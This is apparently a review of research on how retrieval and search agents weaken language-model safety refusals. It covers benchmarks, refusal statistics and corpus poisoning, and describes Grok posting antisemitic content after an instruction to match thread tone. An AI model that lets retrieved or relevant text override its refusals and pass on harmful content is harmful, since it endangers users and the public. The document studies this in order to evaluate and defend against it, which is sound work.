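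The uncensored models also differed in how often they refused. The uncensored Qwen refused only 6% to 16% of the requests on each test, so the process clearly worked on it. The uncensored Mistral still refused 93% of the BBQ questions, so an agent could refuse less often than it did and still refuse most of them. Removing the refusal pattern may have had little effect there because declining to generalise about a social group differs from refusing a dangerous request.

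A supplementary experiment by Yu and colleagues adds support for the claim. They built another Wikipedia agent that used dense retrieval, as many business systems do, and tested it with Llama. The agent refused 68% of the XSTest prompts and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 78% and 54% for the uncensored Llama. The agent also refused no more than the uncensored model on either test of bias. This shows that the loss of refusals isn't limited to keyword search, a question An and colleagues' work had left open.

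Even in that experiment, fewer refusals did not always mean worse answers. The dense-retrieval agent's safety score on XSTest was 4.59, slightly better than the uncensored model's 4.41. On SafeArena it was slightly worse, at 3.54 against 3.61. Retrieval can reduce refusals to the level of an uncensored model, but in most of these tests it didn't.

### Bias or a factual answer?

The agents' bias scores fell along with their refusal rates. A lower score means the judge found more stereotyping. On BBQ, Gemma's score dropped from 4.83 to between 2.22 and 2.88, below the uncensored Gemma's 4.39. GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 4.28 to between 3.13 and 3.54.

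It is unclear how much of this is harmful, because Yu and colleagues had to change the questions. BBQ normally describes a scene and asks about the people in it. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model must say which is more likely to be the secretary. Nothing in the scene settles this, so a model that chooses the woman is relying on a stereotype. Search engines can't find pages about invented scenes, so Yu and colleagues shortened these questions to ones like "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?"

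An agent can answer the shorter question by finding the relevant statistics, which show that most secretaries in many countries are women. The judge gave high scores to responses that avoided stereotypes or discussed them critically, so a short, accurate answer could score badly. In Yu and colleagues' example about domestic violence, the Wikipedia agent emphasised female victims. They describe the answer as statistically supported but say it might reinforce a stereotype.

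Some of the drop in refusals on BBQ may therefore be an improvement, because a user who asks a factual question about occupations would usually prefer figures to a refusal. AIR-Bench's requests are also short, but they come from a set of prompts about discrimination, so this argument applies less well to them. The two tests of harmful requests provide the clearest evidence that safety declined.

### The effect of one document, better searches and larger models

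To find out which part of retrieval weakens refusals, Yu and colleagues built three Wikipedia agents on Llama 3.2 3B. The simplest made one search and received one document. The second made four rounds of searches and received up to ten documents each time. The third did the same but used software that had learned to write better search queries.

Most of the decline appeared with the agent that read one document. More searches and documents lowered refusals and scores only a little further. An and colleagues also found a large effect from the first paragraph, but in their tests extra paragraphs did more damage. They added text to an otherwise similar prompt, while Yu and colleagues' simplest agent introduced a document, a search tool and new instructions together, any of which could have lowered refusals.

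Better searches didn't restore safety. The improved queries raised the share of relevant documents among the first five results from 16.8% to 49.7% on HoVer, a separate fact-checking test. The agent with better searches still refused less often than the model without retrieval, though it was often slightly safer than the agent with worse searches. So the decline didn't happen just because irrelevant pages confused a small model.

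These tests do not establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved context. The researchers varied how much the agents read and how accurately they searched, but not whether the pages contained harmful answers. An agent with web access can find such pages, and they give an example of one that could retrieve dangerous content and pass it on. An and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that harmless documents are enough to weaken refusals, because they labelled the documents.

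Retrieval did not make answers to harmless prompts less safe. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, Llama's average safety score was 4.39 without retrieval and 4.45 with web access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who ask ordinary questions are therefore unlikely to notice the problem, and developers who test only on ordinary questions won't find it.

Larger models lost fewer of their refusals. The smallest Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, refused 99% of the XSTest prompts without retrieval and 68% when retrieving from Wikipedia, while the 27-billion-parameter version refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 58 percentage points in the smaller model and 21 in the larger. Refusals fell at every size, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but the trend is a reason not to apply the results from three-billion-parameter models to much larger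 ones.

More capable agents may also have more opportunities to fail. Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that could use several tools and plan its own work. Operator refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, while their baseline without tools refused 97%. On BBQ, Operator refused 42% and the baseline refused 92%. These results show that the problem wasn't limited to small research models, but they don't measure the effect of retrieval, because Operator differed from the baseline in many ways besides search.

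Yu and colleagues suggest two possible causes, both close to An and colleagues' explanation. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat the task as summarising information instead of judging a request, or the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. Refusals should fall even when the search returns nothing if the instructions are the cause, and even when someone pastes the retrieved text into an ordinary chat if the text is.

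### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's commercial chatbot on the social network X, followed other people's text over its own safeguards, praising Adolf Hitler and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories in public replies to users. According to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, the company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had Grok refer to "existing X user posts; including when such posts contained extremist views".

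The company said it had experimented with Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to particular lines. One was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, this made Grok "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread" over responding responsibly or refusing.

This account fits the idea that text in a model's input, combined with an instruction to use it, can override a refusal. But Grok is a poor example of harmless documents causing harm, since some of the posts were extremist and the instructions told it to imitate them. The company also had a reason to blame a few lines of text. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and attributes the posts to Elon Musk's efforts to give the chatbot his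 political views.

A few days later, xAI described a different fault that did involve a web search, in an explanation Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The question was harmless, but the model treated an offensive joke as a fact about itself. To fix this, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. That keeps the meme out of the model's input, but it doesn't make the model better at rejecting similar material when it searches for something else.

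## The case that the danger lies mainly in documents that hold the harmful answer

An and colleagues' figures also fit the view that a model becomes much more harmful when it retrieves a document containing the harmful answer, while the effect of other documents depends on the model. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers about four times as often when it received a harmful paragraph, but the retriever seldom found one. A chemical company or a security firm might have many more such passages in its files.

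To test this, Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed a benchmark in which they chose the documents themselves and changed one thing at a time. In earlier studies, the retriever selected the documents, so their content varied from question to question in ways the researchers did not control.

### From 987 questions to 346

They adapted their 20 subcategories, including fraud, kidnapping, chemical weapons and self-harm, from a list of hazards by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They left out privacy and copyright because Wikipedia should contain little private or pirated material, and they left out legal and medical advice because harm there depends heavily on context. They also left out requests to write harmful content, such as propaganda, because the benchmark tests question answering.

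For each subcategory, they picked Wikipedia categories likely to contain dangerous information and gave the articles to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude first judged whether an article had specific details that could help someone cause harm, such as a technique, a material or a quantity. Articles that merely discussed a dangerous subject did not qualify, and they told Claude to reject an article when in doubt. If an article qualified, Claude wrote questions that a malicious user might realistically ask and that the article could help answer. It also copied out the relevant passages and summarised what an unsafe answer would contain.

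This produced 987 questions, spread unevenly across subcategories. Explosives accounted for 304 and cyberattacks for 135, while radiological weapons had only seven. A model's score on the full set would depend heavily on those two groups, so the experiments used a balanced version with at most 20 questions per subcategory, or 346 in total. The balanced set still has only five questions on biological weapons and seven on radiological weapons.

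Each question went to the model under four conditions:

| Condition | Documents in the input | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | Use only your own knowledge |
| Oracle | One article with all or part of the answer | Use only the documents |
| On-topic | Usually three articles on the subject, without the answer | Use only the documents |
| Random | Usually three harmless articles on unrelated subjects, such as birds or garden plants | Use only the documents |

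Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked whether the oracle and on-topic documents answered the questions. The oracle article fully answered 200 of the 346 questions and partly answered the other 146. None of the on-topic sets answered their question, because the researchers dropped any question whose set did.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and collected 6,920 responses in all. It excluded commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

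### Whether the answer gets through

The first measure was accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with the summary of the unsafe answer and marked it accurate if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or workable methods in the summary. Warnings and disclaimers made no difference. Two human annotators checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 95% and 96% of them. As the questions are harmful, a high score in this table is bad:

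| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The oracle article raised accuracy in every model, by 31 to 67 percentage points. Llama conveyed the harmful information in response to 6.4% of the questions when it had no documents and 41.3% when it had the oracle article. Its rate was slightly below 6.4% with on-topic articles and almost zero with random ones.

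These figures do not measure how harmful the responses were. An accurate response might be a dry description of a historical event or an excerpt from a public Wikipedia article. A response can also be harmful without being accurate, for instance if it recommends a dangerous method that the article doesn't mention.

To measure harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judge models, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and counted a response as unsafe when at least two flagged it. The judges agreed only moderately but showed similar trends. Across all models and conditions, the majority vote labelled 17.4% of responses unsafe, whereas the accuracy figures above average about 24%. The researchers also read responses that were accurate but not flagged. Many described historical events or non-violent crimes, and the researchers thought the judges should probably have flagged some of these.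 In others, the model gave the information but said it was for educational purposes only.

All five models gave the most unsafe responses in the oracle condition and the fewest in the random one. The oracle article increased unsafe responses most on technical subjects, including explosives, drugs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps because it supplied information the models lacked. Ministral and Qwen also answered questions about suicide and self-harm more often, while the other three models mostly handled them safely.

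When the articles were on topic but did not contain the harmful answer, the unsafe response rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their levels without documents or fell below them. Phi-4's rate rose slightly but remained very low. Only Qwen gave substantially more unsafe responses with these articles than with none.

### The exception

Qwen's responses to one question about a chemical weapon varied with the documents it was given. Without documents, it refused and warned that the information was dangerous. With the oracle article, it gave the technical details. With on-topic articles, it correctly said that they did not contain the information, but then offered its own list of steps. With random articles, it said only that they were about rivers and garden plants.

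The third response fits the pattern An and colleagues described, in which harmless text on a subject leads a model to reveal harmful information it learned in training. The response also broke the instruction to use only the documents. The random articles came with the same instruction, so the subject of the documents must have made the difference in this case.

Across the whole test, on-topic articles raised the share of questions for which Qwen gave the expected answer only from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five more questions out of 346. The judges flagged more of its responses than before, so much of the added harm probably came from general guidance that the missing article did not contain. A test that checked only for the expected answer would have largely missed that added harm.

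Indira Saravanan and Fraser suspect that the cause is how Qwen's developers trained it, but they did not investigate this. They also ran each question only once per condition, so individual answers could change on a repeat. Qwen was the only clear exception among five models, which is too few to tell whether such exceptions are rare or common.

### Refusing and having nothing to say

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the 4,065 responses that an earlier check had labelled as refusals into two groups: unwillingness to help and lack of information. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with random ones.

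In one example, Phi-4 was asked about a way to kill people. Without documents, it replied that discussing the method was inappropriate and unsafe, and suggested contacting the authorities or a support organisation. With random articles, it replied that it had no information on the method because the documents were about gardening. Both responses are safe, but the second gives no sign that the request was a problem. Qwen's reply to the chemical weapon question went further and requested more relevant documents from the user.

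A model that refuses for lack of information may stop refusing as soon as the corpus changes. Ministral gave the expected answer to 0.9% of the questions with random articles and 90.7% with the oracle article. The low rate with random articles is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model would help if it had the information. A company that tested such a model on its staff handbook could conclude that it was very safe, then add a library of engineering manuals without testing it again.

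Refusals based on a lack of information can also fail when the corpus stays the same. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that noisy or irrelevant search results can make models worse at declining questions they should not answer. Refusal rates also depend on the model. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) compared two systems that were identical except that one used Apertus, an open model, and the other used GPT-5. On questions outside the system's intended scope, the Apertus version's refusal rate was about 50 percentage points lower.

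The labels for the two kinds of refusal are less reliable than the accuracy labels. Human annotators agreed with about 85% of the refusal labels. In nearly all the disputed cases, the humans thought the model had not refused, because it said it lacked the documents and then answered from general knowledge. If the same mistake occurs throughout the whole set, the true number of refusals for lack of information is somewhat lower.

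This distinction also makes the on-topic results harder to interpret. The models could use everything they knew when they had no documents, but when given on-topic articles they had to rely on those texts, which did not contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would decline all 346 questions, even if it would otherwise have answered them. Gemma's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 8.7% with on-topic articles, and some of that drop probably came from following the instruction rather than from caution.

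A stable unsafe-response rate could therefore hide weaker safety refusals. The model might now answer some requests it used to decline as harmful, while failing to answer others because the articles don't help, and the two changes would cancel out in the total. An and colleagues found that letting models use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference, so the instruction may matter less than this argument suggests. However, they tested other models and questions. The on-topic results are good evidence that relevant documents need not make a system's output more harmful, but weaker evidence that the model is still unwilling to answer harmful requests.

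The random condition has a similar problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser take its low rates as evidence that long text alone does not make models unsafe. But in the one example they print in full, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900. Unless this example is unusual, part of the effect they attribute to subject matter could come from length.

### Do better readers give more harmful answers?

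An and colleagues suspected that their Gemma model looked safe only because it was bad at using documents. If so, models that read documents well should give more harmful answers when the documents contain them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this by also giving the models 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, an existing RAG benchmark. In its mixed condition, the documents include both useful evidence and distractors.

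| Model | Harmless, no documents | Harmless, mixed | Harmless, oracle | Harmful, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6% | 33.3% | 91.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3% | 30.2% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 20.4% | 87.8% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2% | 28.3% | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6% | 24.1% | 82.4% | 82.9% |

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models that scored higher on harmless questions with the oracle document tended to score lower on harmful ones (r = −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They suggest that larger, more capable models may also have better safeguards. Phi-4, the largest of the five, fits this explanation well, but Gemma, the second largest, gave the harmful answer almost twice as often as the smaller Llama.

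Five models are too few to establish the trend. By the usual method, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the data are compatible with an almost perfect negative correlation, no correlation, or a moderate positive one. Removing Phi-4 alone weakens the correlation to −0.50.

The test also can't settle An and colleagues' suspicion about Gemma, because learning whether poor reading makes a model look safe would require including some poor readers. All five models here used the documents well, scoring between 82% and 92% on harmless questions with the oracle document. An and colleagues' Gemma, an older and smaller model, scored 42.5% in a similar test. The results do show that two models can be about equally good at reading documents but differ greatly in how often they pass on harmful content from them.

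### How often the answer turns up

The benchmark supplies the harmful answer for every question in the oracle condition, which no real corpus would do. To estimate the effect on a working system, let h be the share of harmful questions for which the retriever finds the answer. If a model conveys the harmful information at rate a₁ with the oracle article, a₂ with on-topic articles and a₀ without documents, then retrieval increases the amount it gives away when

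h·a₁ + (1 − h)·a₂ > a₀

For Llama, the threshold is h = (6.4 − 4.3) / (41.3 − 4.3), or about 5.7%. It is about 10% for Ministral and 26% for Gemma. Phi-4 and Qwen have no threshold, because their rates were slightly higher with on-topic articles alone than with no documents.

An and colleagues found harmful paragraphs in 5.3% of their retrieved sets, close to Llama's threshold, so retrieval would hardly change how often Llama conveyed the expected answer. This calculation is rough because it uses accuracy rather than judged harm and combines two different sets of questions. But it shows that the same model could give away less harmful information with one corpus than it would without retrieval, and far more with another.

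A better retriever can raise h without any change to the corpus. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested how often six retrievers found the passage that matched a harmful request. An open model with weak safeguards wrote one passage in response to each of 520 such requests, and these were mixed with text from Wikipedia. DPR, an older dense retriever, ranked the matching passage first for 16% of the requests and in the top five for 34%. NV-Embed, a newer retriever built on a large language model, ranked it first for 59% and in the top five for 78%.

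NV-Embed also did better than DPR on ordinary questions, ranking a relevant passage first for 60% of the queries in Natural Questions, compared with 45% for DPR. An operator would therefore have good reason to switch to NV-Embed, but doing so would make harmful passages easier to find. Two of the six retrievers used safety-trained language models, but these two found the harmful passages about as readily as the others.

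BehnamGhader and colleagues then gave three aligned models up to ten retrieved passages, and all three produced more harmful responses than they had without them. With ten passages, a judge model flagged 67% of Llama 3 8B's responses as harmful, about twice the rate An and colleagues found when they gave the same model harmful Wikipedia paragraphs. The passages probably explain much of the gap, because a model had written each one to fulfil a particular request, whereas Wikipedia's editors write about dangerous things for other reasons.

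This supports the view that supplying the answer makes aligned models much more harmful. However, the experiment had no comparison with harmless passages, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the harmful content. A retriever built on a language model may also find machine-written passages more easily than real ones, as BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone able to add documents to a corpus could plant such passages, an attack known as corpus poisoning.

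### Why the two main studies differ

An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most of the models they tested less safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models with on-topic documents, which clearly made only one of them less safe. Differences between the models may explain some of this discrepancy, but even closely related models gave different results. In the first study, harmless documents sharply raised Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe responses. In the second, on-topic documents left the rate for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, roughly the same as without documents, or lower.

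The choice of questions probably affects the results too. Many of the unsafe answers in An and colleagues' study involved misinformation, political campaigning or tailored advice. One of their models used harmless facts to write a misleading speech about climate change. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out most requests for harmful writing of this kind. Its questions ask for particular facts or methods, which a model is less able to provide when the documents lack them. The benchmark may therefore have removed some of the cases where harmless documents do the most damage.

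The studies also used different tests to separate harmless documents from harmful ones. An and colleagues used safety judgements of the text to identify paragraphs with a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser classed an article as an oracle document if it could help to answer the question, even partially. An encyclopaedia article on the history of a weapon might pass a safety check and still contain part of the answer. Some of the paragraphs that An and colleagues called harmless could therefore have counted as oracle documents in the later study. If many did, the two sets of results are closer than they appear.

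### Testing the model alone

Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results attribute more of the danger to documents that contain the answer, but they agree with An and colleagues that safety tests without retrieval do not carry over to systems with it. Phi-4 was the safest of the five models and Llama the second safest, both with and without retrieval, so the tests without retrieval were of some use. But Qwen ranked third without documents and last with either oracle or on-topic ones. A developer choosing between Qwen, Gemma and Ministral based on a test without documents would have picked the worst of the three for a RAG system.

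Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment*, which tested an Apertus system that answered from World Bank documents, concludes that the model's published safety record is not enough to judge the system built on it. *COMPASS* (2026) found that basic RAG raised harmful-response rates across several models. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on. The last two comparisons measure whole systems, so they show that retrieval made the output more harmful but not which documents were responsible.

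Qwen's results are one reason to doubt that documents with the answer cause nearly all the harm. If they did, an operator could solve most of the problem by finding and removing them. Nawal and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They attribute the harmful content in their models' responses to the models themselves, since even pages opposing the harmful act made compliance more likely. Half of the eight models they tested are from the Qwen 2.5 family, so their average may overstate the effect on other models.

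## Whether length, topic or delivery of the retrieved text lowers refusals

An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that on-topic articles clearly did so in only one model out of five. To explain the disagreement, we need to know which feature of retrieval weakens refusals. Retrieval makes the input longer, fills it with text about the subject of the request, and often delivers that text through a search tool with instructions to use it. If length were the cause, any document would weaken refusals. If the subject were the cause, only relevant documents would, and those are the ones a good retriever finds. If delivery were the cause, a developer could address the problem by changing how the model receives the documents, without removing them.

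### A scale for comparing models

Percentage points are a poor way to compare models that start from different levels of safety, so it helps to use odds. Let p₀ be the probability that a model complies with a harmful request without documents, and p₁ the probability with them. The effect of the documents is

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

This is how much the documents change the log-odds of complying rather than refusing. Zero means no change, and each increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of complying.

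In An and colleagues' test, harmless documents raised the unsafe-response rate from 0.3% to 7.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o. The increases are almost the same in percentage points (7.6 and 7.8), but the odds of an unsafe response rose by a factor of about 28 for Llama and about 3.4 for GPT-4o (log-odds shifts of 3.35 and 1.24). Llama still gave unsafe responses less often than GPT-4o, but its rate rose much more relative to where it started. Llama's factor is imprecise because its starting rate is so low. The reported 0.3% could be a rounded value of anything between 0.25% and 0.35%, which puts the factor between about 24 and 34.

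These rates are calculated over thousands of questions, so they do not give the probability of an unsafe answer to any one of them. A rate of 7.9% could mean that every request became a little more likely to succeed, or that about one request in 13 went from certain refusal to certain compliance while the others did not change. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the shift for individual requests, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

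### The same page, delivered in different ways

Nawal and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what the added text does. They collected 1,405 real web pages about 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to five pages per request. GPT-4 rated each page's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and they kept only pages that scored at least 3. GPT-4 also rated each page's stance, from 1 for opposing the harmful act to 5 for supplying what the request asks for. Two people re-scored 300 pages and largely agreed with these ratings.

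Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received the requests under four conditions. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What happens | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The user makes the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Inline | The prompt contains the text of the page, followed by the request | 2.47 |
| Two-step | The user asks the model to open the page, then makes the request in a second message | 2.44 |
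| Agent | One message gives the page's address and the request, and the model opens the page before answering | 2.66 |

The model read the same saved copy of a page under each condition, so differences between the last three rows come from the delivery. Delivery affects the score, but less than the presence of the text does. Pasting the page into the prompt raised the average score by 0.67 points, and having the model fetch it as an agent added another 0.19, so the text alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the total rise. The share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with the agent.

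The agent and two-step conditions use the same tool and page, but differ in whether the model has seen the harmful request when it opens the page. Seven of the eight models gave more harmful responses when they had already seen the request, and the average increase across all eight was 0.22 points. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. In their view, a model that has already acted on a request by fetching a page for it becomes less likely to refuse. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap shrank from 0.41 points in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest.

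A further test on six models ruled out some other explanations. One was that the second message helps only by giving the model another chance to refuse. Putting a harmless exchange before the usual agent prompt lowered the score by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for the two-step version. Adding unrelated questions between opening the page and making the request also made little difference.

However, the position of the request could explain the results equally well. The harmful request comes last in the inline and two-step versions, while in the agent version a whole web page separates it from the answer. The two versions that end with the request have almost identical scores, although only one involves a tool. A version that pasted the request first and the page second would help separate the effect of position from that of commitment, but Nawal and colleagues did not report one.

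All of these tests supply the page's address, which an agent would otherwise have to search for. An agent that refuses before it searches avoids the problem. In a separate check, 11 models received the harmful requests with an optional tool and an instruction to consult the web. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to open a page for 1.4% of requests, the lowest share, and the smallest Qwen did so for 85.1%, the highest.

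### Pages that argue against the act

With the agent, harm scores rose as the pages became more helpful to the user, from an average of 2.25 with pages that opposed the act to 2.91 with pages that supplied what the user wanted. Even the opposing pages produced a score 25% higher than no page, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. In one example, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page. When it had a page telling staff what to do if they received such a threat, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

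They then replaced the opposing pages with ones on unrelated subjects, and the increase disappeared.

| Model | No page | Relevant page opposing the act | Unrelated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 2.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 2.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 1.61 |
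| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

The 25% figure depends heavily on the four Qwen models, whose average rise was 37%, compared with 12% for the other four. The Qwen figure may itself be too high, because for all four models the difference in the table is above the upper limit of the study's own 95% confidence interval. The differences and the intervals were presumably calculated from different sets of requests or different baselines. The midpoints of the eight models' intervals average about 0.26 points, a rise of roughly 14%.

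The model-by-model results also make the disagreement with Indira Saravanan and Fraser look smaller. The two studies share three models and agree on all of them. Relevant text without the harmful answer made Qwen 2.5 7B clearly more harmful and had little or no effect on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different requests, documents and judges, so their agreement is good evidence that the effect depends on how a model was built. It also means a study's headline number depends on which models the researchers chose.

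### Does an unrelated page only leave the model with nothing to say?

The unrelated pages covered cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a flaw in Linux, and some gave instructions. Even so, the average score with these pages across all five stances was only 1.72, so dangerous text seems to lower refusals only when it matches the request.

That conclusion has the same weakness as Indira Saravanan and Fraser's random condition. Under the agent prompt, the model had to carry out the request based on the page, so the low score could reflect a lack of information rather than a firm refusal.

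Another experiment in the same study mostly answers this objection, although Nawal and colleagues ran it for a different purpose. They had six models open Wikipedia's article on bicycles and then respond to the harmful request. The instruction to respond didn't mention the article and left the models free to use everything they knew. Their scores averaged about 1.74, compared with 1.80 when the same models had no page. Opening an unrelated page and having its text in the input did not make these models noticeably more harmful.

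The bicycle test shows that an unrelated page is not enough to lower refusals. But it changed both the page's subject and the instruction to use the page, so it doesn't show whether a relevant page would be enough if the user never referred to it.

### How much each part adds

Nawal and colleagues summarise the effect of a relevant page as a sum:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

ΔH is the increase in the harm score when the model has a page, compared with having none. B is 1 if the model opens the page after seeing the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The stance s runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for a page that supplies it. The constant α is therefore the increase from relevance alone, when the page opposes the act and there is no commitment effect.

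Their averages give β = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. They do not report α, but if the parts add up, it must be about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23. For an agent that opens a page supplying the harmful content, the total rise is then 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 = 1.11 points. About 60% of that rise comes from the page supplying the harmful content rather than opposing it, and about 20% each from relevance and the timing of the fetch.

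By this estimate, the content of the document does more damage than its relevance alone, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results suggest. But the sum describes the scores only roughly. They jumped from 2.25 to 2.73 between the first and second levels of stance and then barely moved until the fifth, rather than rising in a straight line. Pages at different levels also differed in length, source and wording, so γ measures more than stance. The timing effect was only about half as large with unrelated pages (0.12 points), so the parts of the sum are not independent.

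The effects were much weaker in some commercial models. An opposing page raised the score by 0.07 points for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude had refused every request when it had no page, so its score could only rise. Opening the page after the request made five of six models more harmful than the two-step version did, by 0.04 to 0.31 points, but made DeepSeek-V3 0.37 points safer.

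The figures for opposing pages leave out requests for copyrighted text. On those requests, the pages lowered the scores of both Gemini models, Claude and DeepSeek by between 1.75 and 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues explain that these pages are usually about copyright enforcement and don't match the work the user asked for. That is a fair reason to treat the requests separately, but counting them as one category among five would have made the overall result negative for three of the six models.

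### Measuring the shift for single requests

Nawal and colleagues also measured the change in log-odds directly. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a probability to every possible first word. They added up the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". They tested two Qwen models on 50 requests each, all of which had drawn a more harmful response when the model was given an opposing page.

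| Text in the input | Refusal probability, Qwen 7B | Refusal probability, Qwen 14B | Log-odds of refusing, Qwen 7B | Log-odds of refusing, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 92.1% | +4.12 | +5.22 |
| Opposing page | 18.1% | 30.3% | −3.73 | −1.59 |
| Same page with its key terms replaced | 65.4% | 81.0% | +2.38 | +3.33 |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77.0% | 79.0% | +1.82 | +2.09 |

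The opposing page shifted the log-odds towards complying by 7.85 in the smaller model and 6.81 in the larger one. Both shifts are far bigger than the 3.35 calculated above for Llama 3 8B, but they don't represent a typical request because the requests were chosen for cases where the page had made compliance more likely.

The table also shows why pooled rates can mislead. The 7B model's average probabilities (83.4% and 18.1%) give a log-odds shift of 3.1, but the published shift is 7.85, apparently because the researchers calculated the log-odds for each request before averaging. An and colleagues' rates could likewise hide large changes on some requests and none on others.

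Replacing the words that named the harmful subject, while keeping the page's warnings, restored 78% of the lost log-odds of refusal in the smaller model and 72% in the larger. This supports the idea that the subject accounts for most of the loss. The figures also suggest that retrieved text has a general effect, although Nawal and colleagues conclude that the loss of refusals is specific to relevant content. The unrelated page still shifted the log-odds towards complying by 2.3 in the smaller model and 3.1 in the larger, which is 29% and 46% of the full shift. Refusal remained the more likely response, so a test that counted only harmful answers would mostly have missed the change.

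This measure has limits too. The list of refusal openings includes "I", which could also begin an answer or a statement that the page contains nothing useful. A model can also start politely and refuse in its second sentence, which the measure could miss.

If the retrieved page opposes the harmful act, the harmful details in the response must come from somewhere else. For the same two Qwen models, Nawal and colleagues compared each response with the page and with what the model wrote without a page after they disabled its refusals. The response shared more words with the text written without a page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger, though these samples are small. This matches An and colleagues' observation that models given harmless documents add what they learned in training.

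### How much length matters

The 2025 benchmark *LongSafety* compared relevant and irrelevant text of the same length. It tested four models on 400 harmful instructions, giving each instruction alone, with randomly chosen words, with a real text about a different safety issue, and with the relevant text. All four models were least safe with the relevant text, and each was about as safe with the random words as with the text about a different issue.

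The relevance of the text made a large difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the three kinds of text had fairly similar effects on the two Llama 3.1 models. On the full benchmark, the smaller Llama's rate of safe responses fell from 74.2% without text to 13.4% with relevant text, so most of that drop must have come from adding text of any kind, even random words.

A second test varied the length of the retrieved text. The developers took 200 texts of more than 8,000 words, cut them into paragraphs, and kept the most relevant ones up to a set length. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Since each addition was less relevant than what came before, length itself seems to have made the Llama models less safe.

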